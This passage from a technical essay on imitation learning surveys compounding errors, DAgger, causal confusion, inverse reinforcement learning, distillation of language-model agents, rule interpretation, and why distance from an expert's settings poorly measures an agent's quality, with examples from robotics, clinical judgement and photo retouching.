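The newer result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's own, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and one rule covers all the steps. If the expert's choices are partly random, the quadratic growth can return. Foster and colleagues also accept that cloning is probably unstable in practice for reasons that current theory is too coarse to describe.

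Voltages, temperatures and other settings on a continuous scale are harder to imitate, because an agent can't match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the expert's policy is simple and the system would damp small disturbances if left alone. Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that produce indistinguishable demonstrations. A policy that imitates the demonstrations well will destabilise one of the two systems. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

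This problem has partial remedies. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that cloning avoids it if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough and the expert's actions keep the system stable. In robotics, developers often have the policy predict a "chunk" of several actions and carry them all out before observing the situation again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares the worst-case error over *H* steps, which can grow as 2ᴴ without chunks but has a bound of order (k + 1)^(H/k) with chunks of *k* steps. For 20 steps and chunks of five, that is roughly 1,300 instead of a million. A policy that chooses a new action at every step, but bases it on the situation several steps earlier, gets the same reduction, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making fewer decisions.

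### DAgger

The historical remedy for compounding errors is to ask the expert about the situations that the learner gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and called it DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". It is a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy do the task, perhaps with the expert taking over at some steps.
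3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation that came up.
4. Add the answers to the record, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

The experiments covered a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. The expert was a person in the kart-racing game and a planning program in Super Mario Bros.

DAgger's guarantee depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Foster and colleagues write it as μH log|Π| / n, where μ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward if the expert takes every later action. In refinement, μ is usually small because a crystallographer can reload an earlier version of the fit. If a wrong temperature destroys the only sample, μ may be as large as the total reward for the task, and the guarantee is then no better than the older guarantee for cloning. They also found that DAgger has no general advantage over cloning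 with the log loss when the expert follows one fixed rule.

DAgger demands a lot of the expert, who has to say what they would do in every situation without doing the task themselves. Someone who adjusts an instrument by watching how it responds may not know what they would have done from a single snapshot. DAgger adds situations to the record, but like cloning, it still treats any departure from what the expert would have done as an error.

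### Averaging valid choices

Experts often have more than one good option. Suppose half the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left, written as −1, and half pass it on the right, written as +1. A policy trained to minimise squared error will choose the average, 0, and drive into the obstacle.

Under squared error, a policy that always hits the obstacle scores better than one that always avoids it by passing on the left. Steering straight into the obstacle is off by 1 in every case, so its average squared error is 1. Always passing on the left matches the expert in half the cases and is off by 2 in the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

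Developers can avoid this by having the policy represent a distribution of actions and draw one from it. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, this is the usual reason for using diffusion models, which generate an action by gradually refining random noise, to control robots. A language model also assigns separate probabilities to "left" and "right", so it won't average them in a single choice. But over several steps it can combine parts of two sound plans into a bad one, for example by starting to the left and then correcting to the right.

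### Incidental cues

A policy can also reproduce every recorded action for the wrong reason. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl and reach beside it, which works in every training case, but it misses the cup when somebody moves the bowl. De Haan and colleagues called this problem "causal misidentification" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), and it is now commonly called "causal confusion".

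In one common version, the agent learns to repeat the expert's previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If a technician changes a setting at only 2% of steps, the rule "do what you did last time" is right 98% of the time but misses every change. Language-model agents are vulnerable to this because their input normally includes all their previous actions.

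The shared-liability rule at the Chinese logistics carrier was a similar mistake, since it relied on a code that the decision itself could change.

Testing on held-out records won't reveal the problem, because the cup is next to the bowl in those too. Someone has to change the cue and see how the learner responds. De Haan and colleagues' remedy, as summarised in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), trains policies under different assumptions about which inputs cause the expert's actions, then uses targeted interventions to find the right one. They had validated it only in fairly simple synthetic settings. More recently, *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people looked to steer the learner towards the inputs that mattered to them.

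### Inferring a reward

A developer might hope to avoid the problems of copying actions by learning what the expert was trying to achieve and letting the agent work out the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, the classic attempt, starts from a policy and looks for a reward that would make that policy the best one. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible.

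Ng and Russell set out the difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they described every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then carrying on as the expert does. A reward fits the expert if, in every situation and for every alternative action *a*,

Q(s, expert's action) ≥ Q(s, a)

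Q is a weighted sum of the rewards along the way, so if two rewards satisfy these inequalities, their sum and any positive multiple of either also satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies them, because it makes every policy equally good. More recordings of the same behaviour can't narrow down the possible rewards, since all of them are consistent with that behaviour.

An expert's actions can be consistent with more than one reward. This ambiguity makes no practical difference if one reward is just double the other, but other differences matter. On an easy diffraction pattern, the same steps might produce both the lowest χ² and the most physically sensible crystal structure, so a reward for either would fit the crystallographer's log. On a hard pattern, an agent that pursued only a low χ² might accept atoms in impossible places because they brought the calculated curve closer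 to the measured one.

Ng and Russell had to add preferences to choose among the candidate rewards. One, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, favours simple rewards that are zero in all but a few situations. This rules out many odd candidates, but I see no particular reason why an expert's purpose should be simple in that sense.

The basic method assumes that the expert acted optimally, so it treats even a mistake caused by tiredness as evidence of what the expert values. Learning a reward also doesn't by itself prevent compounding errors. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction with the environment.

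### Intents and subgoals

A less ambitious approach is to infer what the expert was trying to do at each moment. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, use the example of people clearing blocks off a table. Some take the red block first and others the green or the blue, but all of them end with an empty table. An ordinary clone combines their choices into a single policy π(a | s), the probability of each action given the situation. A robot that followed this policy might reach for the red block, hesitate, and reach for the blue one.

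IDIL adds a hidden variable *x* for the person's current intent and learns two things:

- π(a | s, x), how someone with a given intent acts
- ζ(x′ | s, x), how intents change as the work proceeds

Nobody can observe the intents, so the algorithm has to infer them. It uses its current model to find the most likely sequence of intents behind each demonstration, generates some trajectories of its own, updates both parts of the model, and repeats the process. Seo and Unhelkar report that it matched or beat recent methods on task performance and was better at inferring intents.

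The developer still has to supply the list of possible intents. An inferred intent may also differ from what the person had in mind, because different combinations of intents and policies can produce the same visible behaviour. Labelling the intents in even a few demonstrations might help, and IDIL can use those labels.

An intent in this sense need not be a purpose. "Red first" is a preference about how to clear the table, while the purpose is an empty table. A subgoal is closer to the purpose of a step because it states what should be true when the step ends. For a background fit, the subgoal might be that the fitted curve follows the baseline between the peaks. An agent with that subgoal could fit a polynomial or join points, whereas an agent that had learned the intent "fit a polynomial" would be limited to polynomials. However, someone has to write a test for the subgoal, and if the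 test is too loose, the agent may pass it with a bad fit.

### Training language-model agents

Drift is a particular problem for language-model agents because their input is the whole history of the task, including their own earlier reasoning. Even if the files in a software project are as an expert would have left them, the history may look nothing like an expert's. The method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) therefore has a student model start each task and an expert model take over partway through. It doesn't tell the expert model that another model wrote the earlier turns.

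In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) let either the student or a larger teacher model act on each turn. The teacher took most turns at first and fewer as training went on. Whichever model acted, the teacher supplied its own action for the student to learn from. The students were small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they worked on repairing real software. The table gives the share of 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that each student solved.

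| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Cloning the teacher's trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Learning only from the student's own trajectories | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger-style mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

For the smaller student, the gain over the next best method is about 18 tasks. Li, Qiang and colleagues also measured how differently the student and teacher rated each next piece of text in situations that the student had reached. With cloning, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as further training on the teacher's trajectories made the student less like the teacher in those situations. With the mixture, it stayed near 0.10.

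This works partly because a language model can label every turn of every trajectory. A human expert might manage a small sample.

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, get more out of a fixed set of expert trajectories. At each recorded step, they ask the student for four possible actions. They discard any that they can't parse or that match the expert's, and keep the one the student thought most likely. Training then pushes the student towards the expert's action a⁺ and away from its own a⁻, with the loss

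−log σ( β [ log π(a⁺|s)/π₀(a⁺|s) − log π(a⁻|s)/π₀(a⁻|s) ] )

Here π₀ is the student after ordinary cloning, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The student never carries out its suggested action, so the method needs no working environment. On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under written rules, the score of a student with 9 billion parameters rose from 21.7% to 41.4%.

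The method treats two actions as matching only if they use the same tool with the same arguments, apart from formatting. A valid alternative becomes a negative example, and training makes the agent less likely to choose it. If a crystallographer used a six-term polynomial and the student suggested eight terms, the method would count the suggestion as a mistake regardless of how well it fit the data. This probably does little harm when most steps have one acceptable tool call, as I suspect many customer-service steps do, but the method seems a poor choice for work in which experts differ.

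*OPID* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does not use expert actions. After the agent finishes a task, a language model reads the trajectory and writes lessons from it, some about the whole task and others about one critical step. Training favours the parts of the agent's response that become more likely when the lesson is included in the context, and also rewards success. With a small Qwen model, success on simulated shopping tasks rose from 63.3% with the reward alone to 74.2%. Because an agent trained this way does not learn by imitating an expert, it would be unsurprising if its actions differed from an expert's.

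### Separating the purpose from the settings

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, divide a policy into structure and numbers, which suits the distinction between purposes and settings. A language model writes the structure as a short program, such as one that steers a racing car back towards the middle of the track. The researchers then fit the program's numbers, such as how sharply to steer, to one human demonstration.

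The first structure is often wrong. In one case the model included a term to damp the car's rotation, although an expert may steer into the rotation on a sharp bend. So the model also writes tests of how the policy should behave, runs them on a log of the policy's driving, and revises the program. One test showed that the car steered towards the centre in only 14.9% of the steps it spent off the track, so the model added a stronger correction for that situation.

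Over ten runs, the refined policy averaged 882, against 767 for the first structure and 637 for an ordinary neural network trained on the same demonstration. The human scored 871. The refined policy's scores also varied much less than the neural network's, with a standard deviation of 29 compared with 259.

The purposes in this system come from the language model, not the driver. This is fine for keeping a car on a track, where everyone agrees what good driving looks like. It's riskier in a specialised laboratory, where the model's idea of good practice may be what the expert has learned to distrust. *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026) instead takes the structure from people's instructions and, again, the numbers from demonstrations. The expert then supplies both, but this brings back the problem that experts can't always state what they know.

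A similar separation is possible for a written trace. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, sort the contents of a trace into incidental residue, information specific to the task, and reusable patterns. Their illustration is a coding agent that has to make a project work with a new version of a library:

1. It runs the tests and finds that the library has dropped a function.
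2. It replaces the function everywhere with the apparent successor.
3. One test passes, but the full set reveals that something else has broken.
4. It undoes the change.
5. It adds a small wrapper that supports the new version and preserves the old behaviour.
6. It runs all the tests again, and they pass.

A model trained to clone this trace would learn to make the sweeping replacement and then undo it, like the children who poked the stick into the useless hole. The particular edits are no use in another project, but the strategy transfers: find the cause, change as little as possible, and run every test before accepting the change. A student that had learned this strategy would skip steps 2 to 4, deviating from its teacher but doing better work.

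The sorting is easy here because we know the outcome and what caused it. In the neutron refinement, a hasty editor might have classified the fixed scale factor as residue.

Luo and colleagues also distinguish between strategies stored in the model's weights, in reusable material such as notes and skills, and in the "harness", the software that controls the agent's workflow. Where a strategy is stored affects how far the agent can depart from it. An agent may ignore a note that recommends running all the tests, but not a harness that blocks any change until the tests pass.

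### Rules that carry their reasons

A written rule is also a compressed record of somebody's judgement, and its wording can miss its purpose. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated airline whose rules let an agent offer compensation to certain customers who complain about a delayed flight and want to change or cancel it. Read literally, the rule denies compensation to a customer who only reports the delay. According to the paper, the airline meant to compensate people for the delay, whether or not they wanted to change or cancel the flight.

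They sort such gaps into three kinds:

- The wording is too narrow. Travel insurance covers cancellation for "health or weather reasons", but these were meant as examples.
- An exception is missing. A shop's rules allow exchanges only for a different version of a product, although a customer with a broken item should be able to get the same one.
- The wording ties together two things that are independent, as in the rule about delays.

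PolicyBank is a memory that holds the agent's interpretation of each rule. Each entry records when the rule applies, what to check, who is eligible and what to do. It also records what the agent has learned about how the rule's wording differs from the actual requirement. After each task, a second language model reads the conversation and a developer's feedback, then adds or revises entries if necessary.

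The test used τ-bench again. For each gap, the researchers wrote up to three new tasks that tested for the same misunderstanding, for a total of 21 airline tasks and 9 shop tasks. The agent attempted these immediately after the original task. The table shows the airline results with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the agent had | Success on one attempt | Success on all of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
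| The written rules only | 1% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, told only pass or fail | 31% | 0% |
| PolicyBank, also told what it should have done | 74% | 48% |
| A human's correction of the rule | 90% | 87% |

The agent succeeded on 66% of the ordinary airline tasks with only the written rules, so its near-total failure on the new ones came from following the rules' wording. The results depended heavily on the explanations it was given. For example, a developer might have told the agent to offer compensation whether or not the customer wants to change the booking, which nearly states the purpose outright. The test therefore shows that an agent can retain a purpose and apply it to new cases, but provides much less evidence about whether it could discover one.

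One entry also became too broad after feedback on the insurance rule. The agent accepted a wider range of reasons and solved the related tasks, but then wrongly allowed a voluntary cancellation. The next revision distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. Even that boundary looks uncertain to me, because in one task where the agent was supposed to cancel, the customer's reason was a "change of plans".

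Choi and colleagues found their gaps where τ-bench's answer key contradicts its written rules. Others had treated these contradictions as mistakes in the key and corrected them. Choi and colleagues treat the key as what the airline wanted, but there is no real airline to confirm this. A real organisation could have the same problem when a developer's correction reflects the developer's opinion rather than the purpose of the rule.

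### Which deviations to expect

What the agent has learned affects where we should expect it to differ from the expert.

| What the agent has learned | Where it should match the expert | Where it is likely to differ |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's actions | Situations that are common in the record | Rare situations, and those that follow its own mistakes |
| The expert's actions, with DAgger | Also in situations it tends to reach itself | Situations for which nobody supplied an answer |
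| A reward | Where the reward and the expert's real purpose favour the same action | Where another action scores higher |
| Intents or subgoals | In the aim of each step | In the order of steps and the means |
| Rules with their reasons | Where the wording serves the reason | Where the wording misses the reason |

A clone should rarely differ from the expert where the data are dense. If the record has hundreds of very similar cases and the expert did the same thing in all of them, a different choice suggests a fault in the training or a misleading cue. In a situation unlike any in the record, a clone's choice depends largely on how it happens to generalise, so agreement with the expert may be luck.

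An agent that pursues a purpose should depart from the expert's recorded actions when conditions differ from those in the record. Suppose a technician sets a voltage so that a detector reads 10, and the reading is the voltage multiplied by the detector's gain. Every detector in the log has a gain of 2, so the technician always chose 5 volts. On a new detector with a gain of 2.5, a clone that has learned to choose 5 volts will get a reading of 12.5, while an agent that has learned to aim for a reading of 10 will choose 4 volts.

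The gain is part of the situation, so the log doesn't cover the situation the agents now face. Although the clone matches the log perfectly and the other agent deviates from it, both should be compared with what the technician would have done with the new detector, which was presumably to choose 4 volts. If an agent that is supposed to pursue the reading still chose 5, its agreement with the log would need investigating.

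## What a difference in settings can show

The easiest way to check an agent is to subtract the expert's setting from the agent's at each step. In the voltage example, the agent correctly set 4 volts where the log had 5. A developer can learn from such a difference only by knowing how much it worsens the result, and that effect often has little to do with the size of the difference.

### Settings that offset each other

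Suppose an expert has found the best values for two settings, and an agent's values differ from them by d = (d₁, d₂). Close to a best point, almost any smooth loss has approximately the form

loss = ½ dᵀHd

where H is a small table of numbers. It records how steeply the loss rises when each setting moves and how the two settings interact. Take

H = [[100, 99], [99, 100]]

which multiplies out to

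loss = 50d₁² + 99d₁d₂ + 50d₂²

One agent sets both values 0.1 too high, so its loss is 0.5 + 0.99 + 0.5 = 1.99. Another sets the first value 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, so the middle term changes sign and its loss is 0.5 − 0.99 + 0.5 = 0.01. Both agents are equally far from the expert, but the first agent's loss is 199 times the second's.

Two sliders that both lighten a photograph behave roughly like this. Raising both overexposes the picture, while raising one and lowering the other leaves it almost unchanged.

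Counting how many settings match the expert's is no better. An agent that copies the expert's second value exactly but sets the first 0.1 too high has a loss of 0.5, fifty times that of the agent whose two values differ from the expert's in opposite directions. A reviewer who changed only one of the latter agent's values to match the expert's would raise its loss substantially.

A developer who knows H can measure distance with dᵀHd instead of the raw difference. Estimating H requires changing the settings slightly, singly and in pairs, and measuring the results. With *k* settings, H has k(k + 1)/2 distinct entries to estimate, which is 3 for two settings and 91 for thirteen. This is practical for software that reruns in seconds, but not for a process that uses up the sample.

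The formula also holds only if the expert's values are the best ones. If they are not, the loss has an extra term proportional to d, so a small step in the right direction improves on the expert.

The assumption that the loss includes everything that matters is harder to defend. The neutron refinement reached physically impossible values because χ² barely changes when the absorption correction and the scale factor change together. A deviation that barely raises the loss may still be a serious error by a standard the loss omits.

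### The cost of deviations over a whole task

Most work is a series of choices, and an early deviation changes the situation at later steps. The performance difference lemma describes this effect exactly. It is usually credited to Kakade and Langford, who used it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

Let V(s) be the total reward to expect from situation *s* if the expert does all the remaining work. As before, Q(s, a) is the total to expect when action *a* comes first. The advantage of the action under the expert's policy is the difference:

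A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An advantage of −2 means that taking this action, instead of letting the expert choose, loses two points even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a task of *T* steps, the lemma is

J(π) − J(π_E) = E_π [ A(s₁, a₁) + A(s₂, a₂) + … + A(s_T, a_T) ]

J(π) is the agent's expected total reward, J(π_E) is the expert's, and E_π is an average over the trajectories the agent produces. The gap between the two expected rewards is the sum of the advantages of the agent's actions, averaged over the situations the agent reaches.

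The proof uses the fact that an action's advantage equals, on average, its immediate reward plus the value of the next situation minus the value of the current one. Adding these advantages up along a trajectory cancels every intermediate value, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves the agent's total reward minus V(s₁), the total the expert would have expected from the same start.

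Distance from the expert's action does not appear in the lemma. An agent that departs from the expert forty times and loses 0.01 points each time loses 0.4 points in total, while one that departs once may lose 5 points, yet a count of mismatches would rank the second agent higher. If the expert's policy is the best possible, no action has a positive advantage, so every deviation is at best harmless. Human experts are rarely that good, so some deviations should be improvements.

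The average over the agent's own situations also matters, because an agent that drifts may incur most of its losses in situations missing from the expert's log.

The advantage of a step also depends on what the expert would have done next. Suppose the agent chooses the two coupled settings in sequence, with the first 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, and the reward is minus the loss. An adaptable expert who took over after the first choice would lower the second setting to compensate, while an expert who follows a fixed recipe would use the usual second value.

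| Agent's step | Advantage if the expert would compensate | Advantage if the expert follows the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| First setting 0.1 too high | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| Second setting 0.1 too low | 0.00 | +0.49 |
| Total | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The two columns necessarily have the same total, but the same first step looks harmless in one and harmful in the other. A reviewer who approves or rejects steps one at a time is therefore assuming something, probably without noticing, about how the expert would have continued.

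### Weighting imitation errors by what they cost

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents EXPLAIN, a method that, unlike ordinary cloning, accounts for advantage. It makes a simple copy, which people can read, of an expert program trained by reinforcement learning. The copy is a linear policy, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the situation's features and turns the scores into probabilities. A policy this simple cannot match a complicated expert everywhere, so it matters where the two differ.

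Trading is the motivating example. Most of the time prices hardly move, so buying or not buying makes little difference. Occasionally the price moves a lot, and most of the profit depends on doing what the expert does at those moments.

EXPLAIN records the expert's trajectories once, with an estimate of Q for every available action as well as the one taken. It then repeatedly adjusts the copy's weights to increase

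E[ A(s, a) ] − η Σ ( π(a|s) − π_E(a|s) )²

The left-hand term is the average advantage of the copy's choices, so an error counts for more where it does more harm. The right-hand term is a cloning penalty that treats all actions alike, and η sets its strength. Without the penalty, training would optimize for the best linear policy whether or not it resembled the expert, and the resulting policy would no longer explain what the expert does.

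The expectation here runs over the expert's situations, whereas the performance difference lemma uses the agent's. The cloning penalty helps to justify the swap, because two policies that choose alike also reach similar situations. Dispoto and colleagues adapt a known lower bound to make this precise:

J(π) − J(π_E) ≥ E[ A(s, a) ] − γ / (2(1 − γ)³) × (largest difference between the policies)²

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier in the bound is about 495,000, so the bound is too loose to mean much unless the two policies are nearly identical. In the pendulum experiments the penalty had a weight of only 0.01. The bound is a good reason to use these two terms, but it is almost no help in predicting how well the trained copy will perform.

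The pendulum experiments test cloning when different actions have the same effect. The copy had to balance a pole by choosing among 100 numbered actions, each of which applied a force equal to three times the sine of a value between 0 and 4π. Because the sine repeats, the copy could produce most forces with any of about four actions, and plain cloning would penalise three of them. Cloning alone got close to the expert, but adding the advantage term raised the average score and made it vary less across six training runs.

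Cloning alone was enough for another task, driving a car out of a valley, because small errors do little harm there. In the trading test, the copy learned to buy when the best offers to buy were larger than the best offers to sell, and to sell short in the opposite case. A trader could check this rule, which was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs.

Dispoto and colleagues deliberately built the duplicate forces into the pendulum, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real work offers equivalent actions. Their expert also had a Q estimate for every alternative. A human expert's log doesn't include these estimates, so someone would have to estimate the outcomes of untried actions.

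### How far experts differ from each other

An agent's setting can differ from an expert's because the expert would have chosen another value on another day, because the agent found an equally good alternative, or because the agent is wrong. One pair of numbers isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but knowing how much experts differ among themselves helps.

Suppose there is an ideal value for a setting, and each expert's choices scatter around it with a standard deviation of 4 units. If two experts scatter independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

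√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7

An agent that always picks the ideal value still differs from either expert by 4 units. A developer who required agreement to within 2 units would reject this agent most of the time, and would also reject either expert when compared with the other.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the agent's own error. If its typical error is *e*, it typically differs from an expert by √(e² + 4²). A measured difference of 5 therefore implies an error of about 3, which makes this agent more accurate than either expert even though it never reproduces their answers exactly. A measured difference well below 4 on new cases would be suspicious. The expert's answer may have leaked into the agent's input, or the expert may have seen the agent's recommendation first, as the auditors at the Chinese logistics carrier did.

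Experts can also have lasting preferences. To separate these from inconsistency, a developer can give an expert the same case again some weeks later without mentioning that it is a repeat. Suppose the two answers typically differ by 2.8 units. The standard deviation within one expert is then 2.8/√2, or about 2 units, which gives a variance of 4. The variance across experts was 16, so the remaining 12, three-quarters of what looked like noise, would come from stable disagreement between experts about the right value.

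Telling whether such a disagreement reflects taste or someone's mistake requires looking at the results, because comparing the settings further cannot show which it is.

With several experts, a developer can compare the agent with the experts' average. If the experts' errors are independent, the average of five is off by 4/√5, or about 1.8 units, which makes it a much better reference than one person. The average fails as a reference if the experts split into two groups, like the drivers who passed the obstacle on different sides.

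### Models that beat the experts they copy

If part of an expert's behaviour is noise, a copy that leaves out the noise should do better than the expert. Psychologists tested this long before language-model agents existed.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, used judgements by 29 clinical psychologists of 861 psychiatric patients. For each patient, a psychologist saw a profile of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire and rated whether the patient was more likely to be psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings:

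rating ≈ c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

The models were fitted only to the psychologists' ratings, without any information about the true diagnoses, yet they were slightly more accurate than the psychologists. On average, the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the actual diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists' ratings.

The usual explanation is that the model always uses the same weights, whereas a psychologist may weigh the same score differently from one day to the next. If everything the model omits is noise, the judge's accuracy equals the model's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between the judge and the model. For example, if the model's accuracy is 0.5 and its correlation with the judge is 0.8, the judge's accuracy is 0.4. But the model may also omit real insight, such as the judge's recognition of an informative combination of scores, and then the judge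 can be more accurate than the model.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, listed this result with four similar comparisons and added two cruder rules. One used random weights with the correct signs. The other put all the predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table shows how each method's predictions correlated with the true outcome.

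| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An artificial value given to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

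The models of the judges beat the judges in every row, but equal weights beat the models every time, and even random weights usually came close to the models or did better. This is evidence against the idea that the models had captured something subtle about expert judgement. The judges' useful knowledge seems to have been which factors to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and the exact weights they used added little or nothing.

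These tasks suit a linear rule unusually well. Somebody had already chosen the relevant predictors and turned them into numbers, and higher values of a favorable predictor generally meant a better outcome. By contrast, a dose or a temperature usually has a best value in the middle, so knowing the direction of its effect is not enough. The judges also made one prediction per case, without acting on it and facing the consequences. Such a model can't use a fact outside its list of predictors, and noticing such facts is often why an expert is called in. The model also reproduces any bias that the judge applies consistently.

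A simpler rule isn't necessarily better, as the four-rule decision tree for parcel audits showed. Goldberg derived his models from what people did over hundreds of cases, while that tree came from what one person thought was important.

Still, the finding matters to anyone who measures an agent by its agreement with an expert. An agent that has learned the expert's rule but not the lapses will disagree with the record of the expert's actions exactly where the expert lapsed.

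### Photo retouching

Photo retouching is a good practical example of this because the settings are explicit and people disagree openly about the result. Editing programs have sliders for brightness, contrast, colour temperature and so on. FiveK, a standard collection of photographs, includes edits of the same pictures by five experts. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) reports that most systems trained on FiveK learn from only one of them, known as expert C, and so reproduce that person's style.

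The studies below measure the distance between finished images, not between slider values. Two combinations of sliders can produce the same picture, so this measure ignores some harmless differences in settings. Comparing slider values would be stricter and probably less informative.

In *FlowTool*, Le, Walton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to set editing sliders from a photograph and a written request such as "make this more cinematic". They first trained it to imitate experts, using 496,693 examples made from recorded edits. Because an expert's settings are only one of several ways to satisfy a request, they then had the model try eight sets of slider values for each request and rewarded the better ones. Half the reward was for closeness to the expert's finished image, and half was a language model's rating of how well the edit fulfilled the request.

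The table shows results on MMArt-Bench, one of their test sets. Distance is the average pixel difference from the expert's image, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how well each edit followed the request.

| System | Distance from the expert's image | Score for following the request |
|---|---|---|
| FlowTool, imitation only | 9.37 | 7.96 |
| FlowTool, after the reward phase | 9.42 | 8.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.77 | 8.34 |
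| JarvisArt | 11.64 | 7.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.13 | 8.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.16 | 8.14 |

JarvisArt, a specialised retouching agent, chose settings closer to the expert's than Opus and Gemini did, but it was clearly the worst of the six at following requests. The reward phase moved FlowTool's settings very slightly further from the expert's and improved its score.

On two other test sets, the reward phase improved the score and brought the images about 3% and 4% closer to the expert's. This is some evidence that a learner should stop copying an expert's settings once it can produce competent edits and somebody can score the results. It comes from automatic scores, though, because the human participants in the study didn't compare the two versions of FlowTool.

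Twenty-two people compared FlowTool's edits of 24 photographs with those of JarvisArt and GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing which system had made which edit, they chose the one that followed the request better and the one that looked better. They preferred FlowTool to JarvisArt in about 70% of judgements on both questions. Although GPT-5.6 Sol's images were further from the expert's than FlowTool's on every test set, people were almost evenly split on which of the two followed the request better (46.6% for FlowTool and 48.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol). They preferred FlowTool's overall look by 54.7% to 37.7%, but with only 24 photographs, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

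Distance from the expert may therefore be some guide to appearance, but it seems a poor guide to whether an edit did what the user asked, which was the purpose of the step.

ATune is an even better test, because its developers trained it without any expert edits. They damaged copies of 10 million stock photographs, for instance by underexposing or blurring them. The model learned how 13 measured attributes, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness, must change to undo the damage. For a new photograph, it predicts how these attributes should change to improve the quality, and a search then adjusts the editing software's sliders until the attributes are close to those targets.

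The targets make a step's purpose concrete by describing the photograph without fixing the slider values. The same model can operate two editors, RawTherapee and darktable, whose tools have different scales and respond differently. Subtracting one editor's slider values from the other's would therefore be meaningless, even though both sets serve the same targets. The search reached 82.8% of the targets in RawTherapee and 77.3% in darktable.

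Goyal and colleagues also compared several systems' edits with expert C's. In the table, the colour difference is how far each edit's colours are from those in expert C's image. The next column is the edit's Q-Align score minus the expert's, where Q-Align is a model that rates image quality. The last column is the share of human votes, excluding ties, that each system won against ATune on FiveK photographs, with a 95% confidence interval.

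| Edit | Colour difference from expert C | Q-Align score relative to expert C | Votes won against ATune |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurOP, trained to copy expert C | 8.77 | +0.027 | 52.8% (47.0–58.5) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.92 | +0.031 | 46.0% (40.3–51.9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.40 | +0.074 | 55.8% (50.2–61.6) |
| No edit | 10.72 | −0.091 | Not tested |
| ATune | 10.79 | +0.078 | |

People liked ATune's edits about as much as NeurOP's, although NeurOP's were the closest to expert C's and ATune's were as far from them as the untouched photographs are. A developer who looked only at the distances would have missed this and concluded that ATune had learned nothing. Astra's edits were also closer to the expert's than Opus's were, but won fewer votes. The margins are small, and only the interval for Opus excludes an even split, so the votes don't establish a firm ranking, but they do show that closeness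 to expert C did not predict what people liked.

On PPR10K, a collection of portraits, the original photographs were closer to the retoucher's versions than any system's edits were. Goyal and colleagues explain that the retoucher worked on particular areas of each portrait, and sliders that affect the whole image can't reproduce that work.

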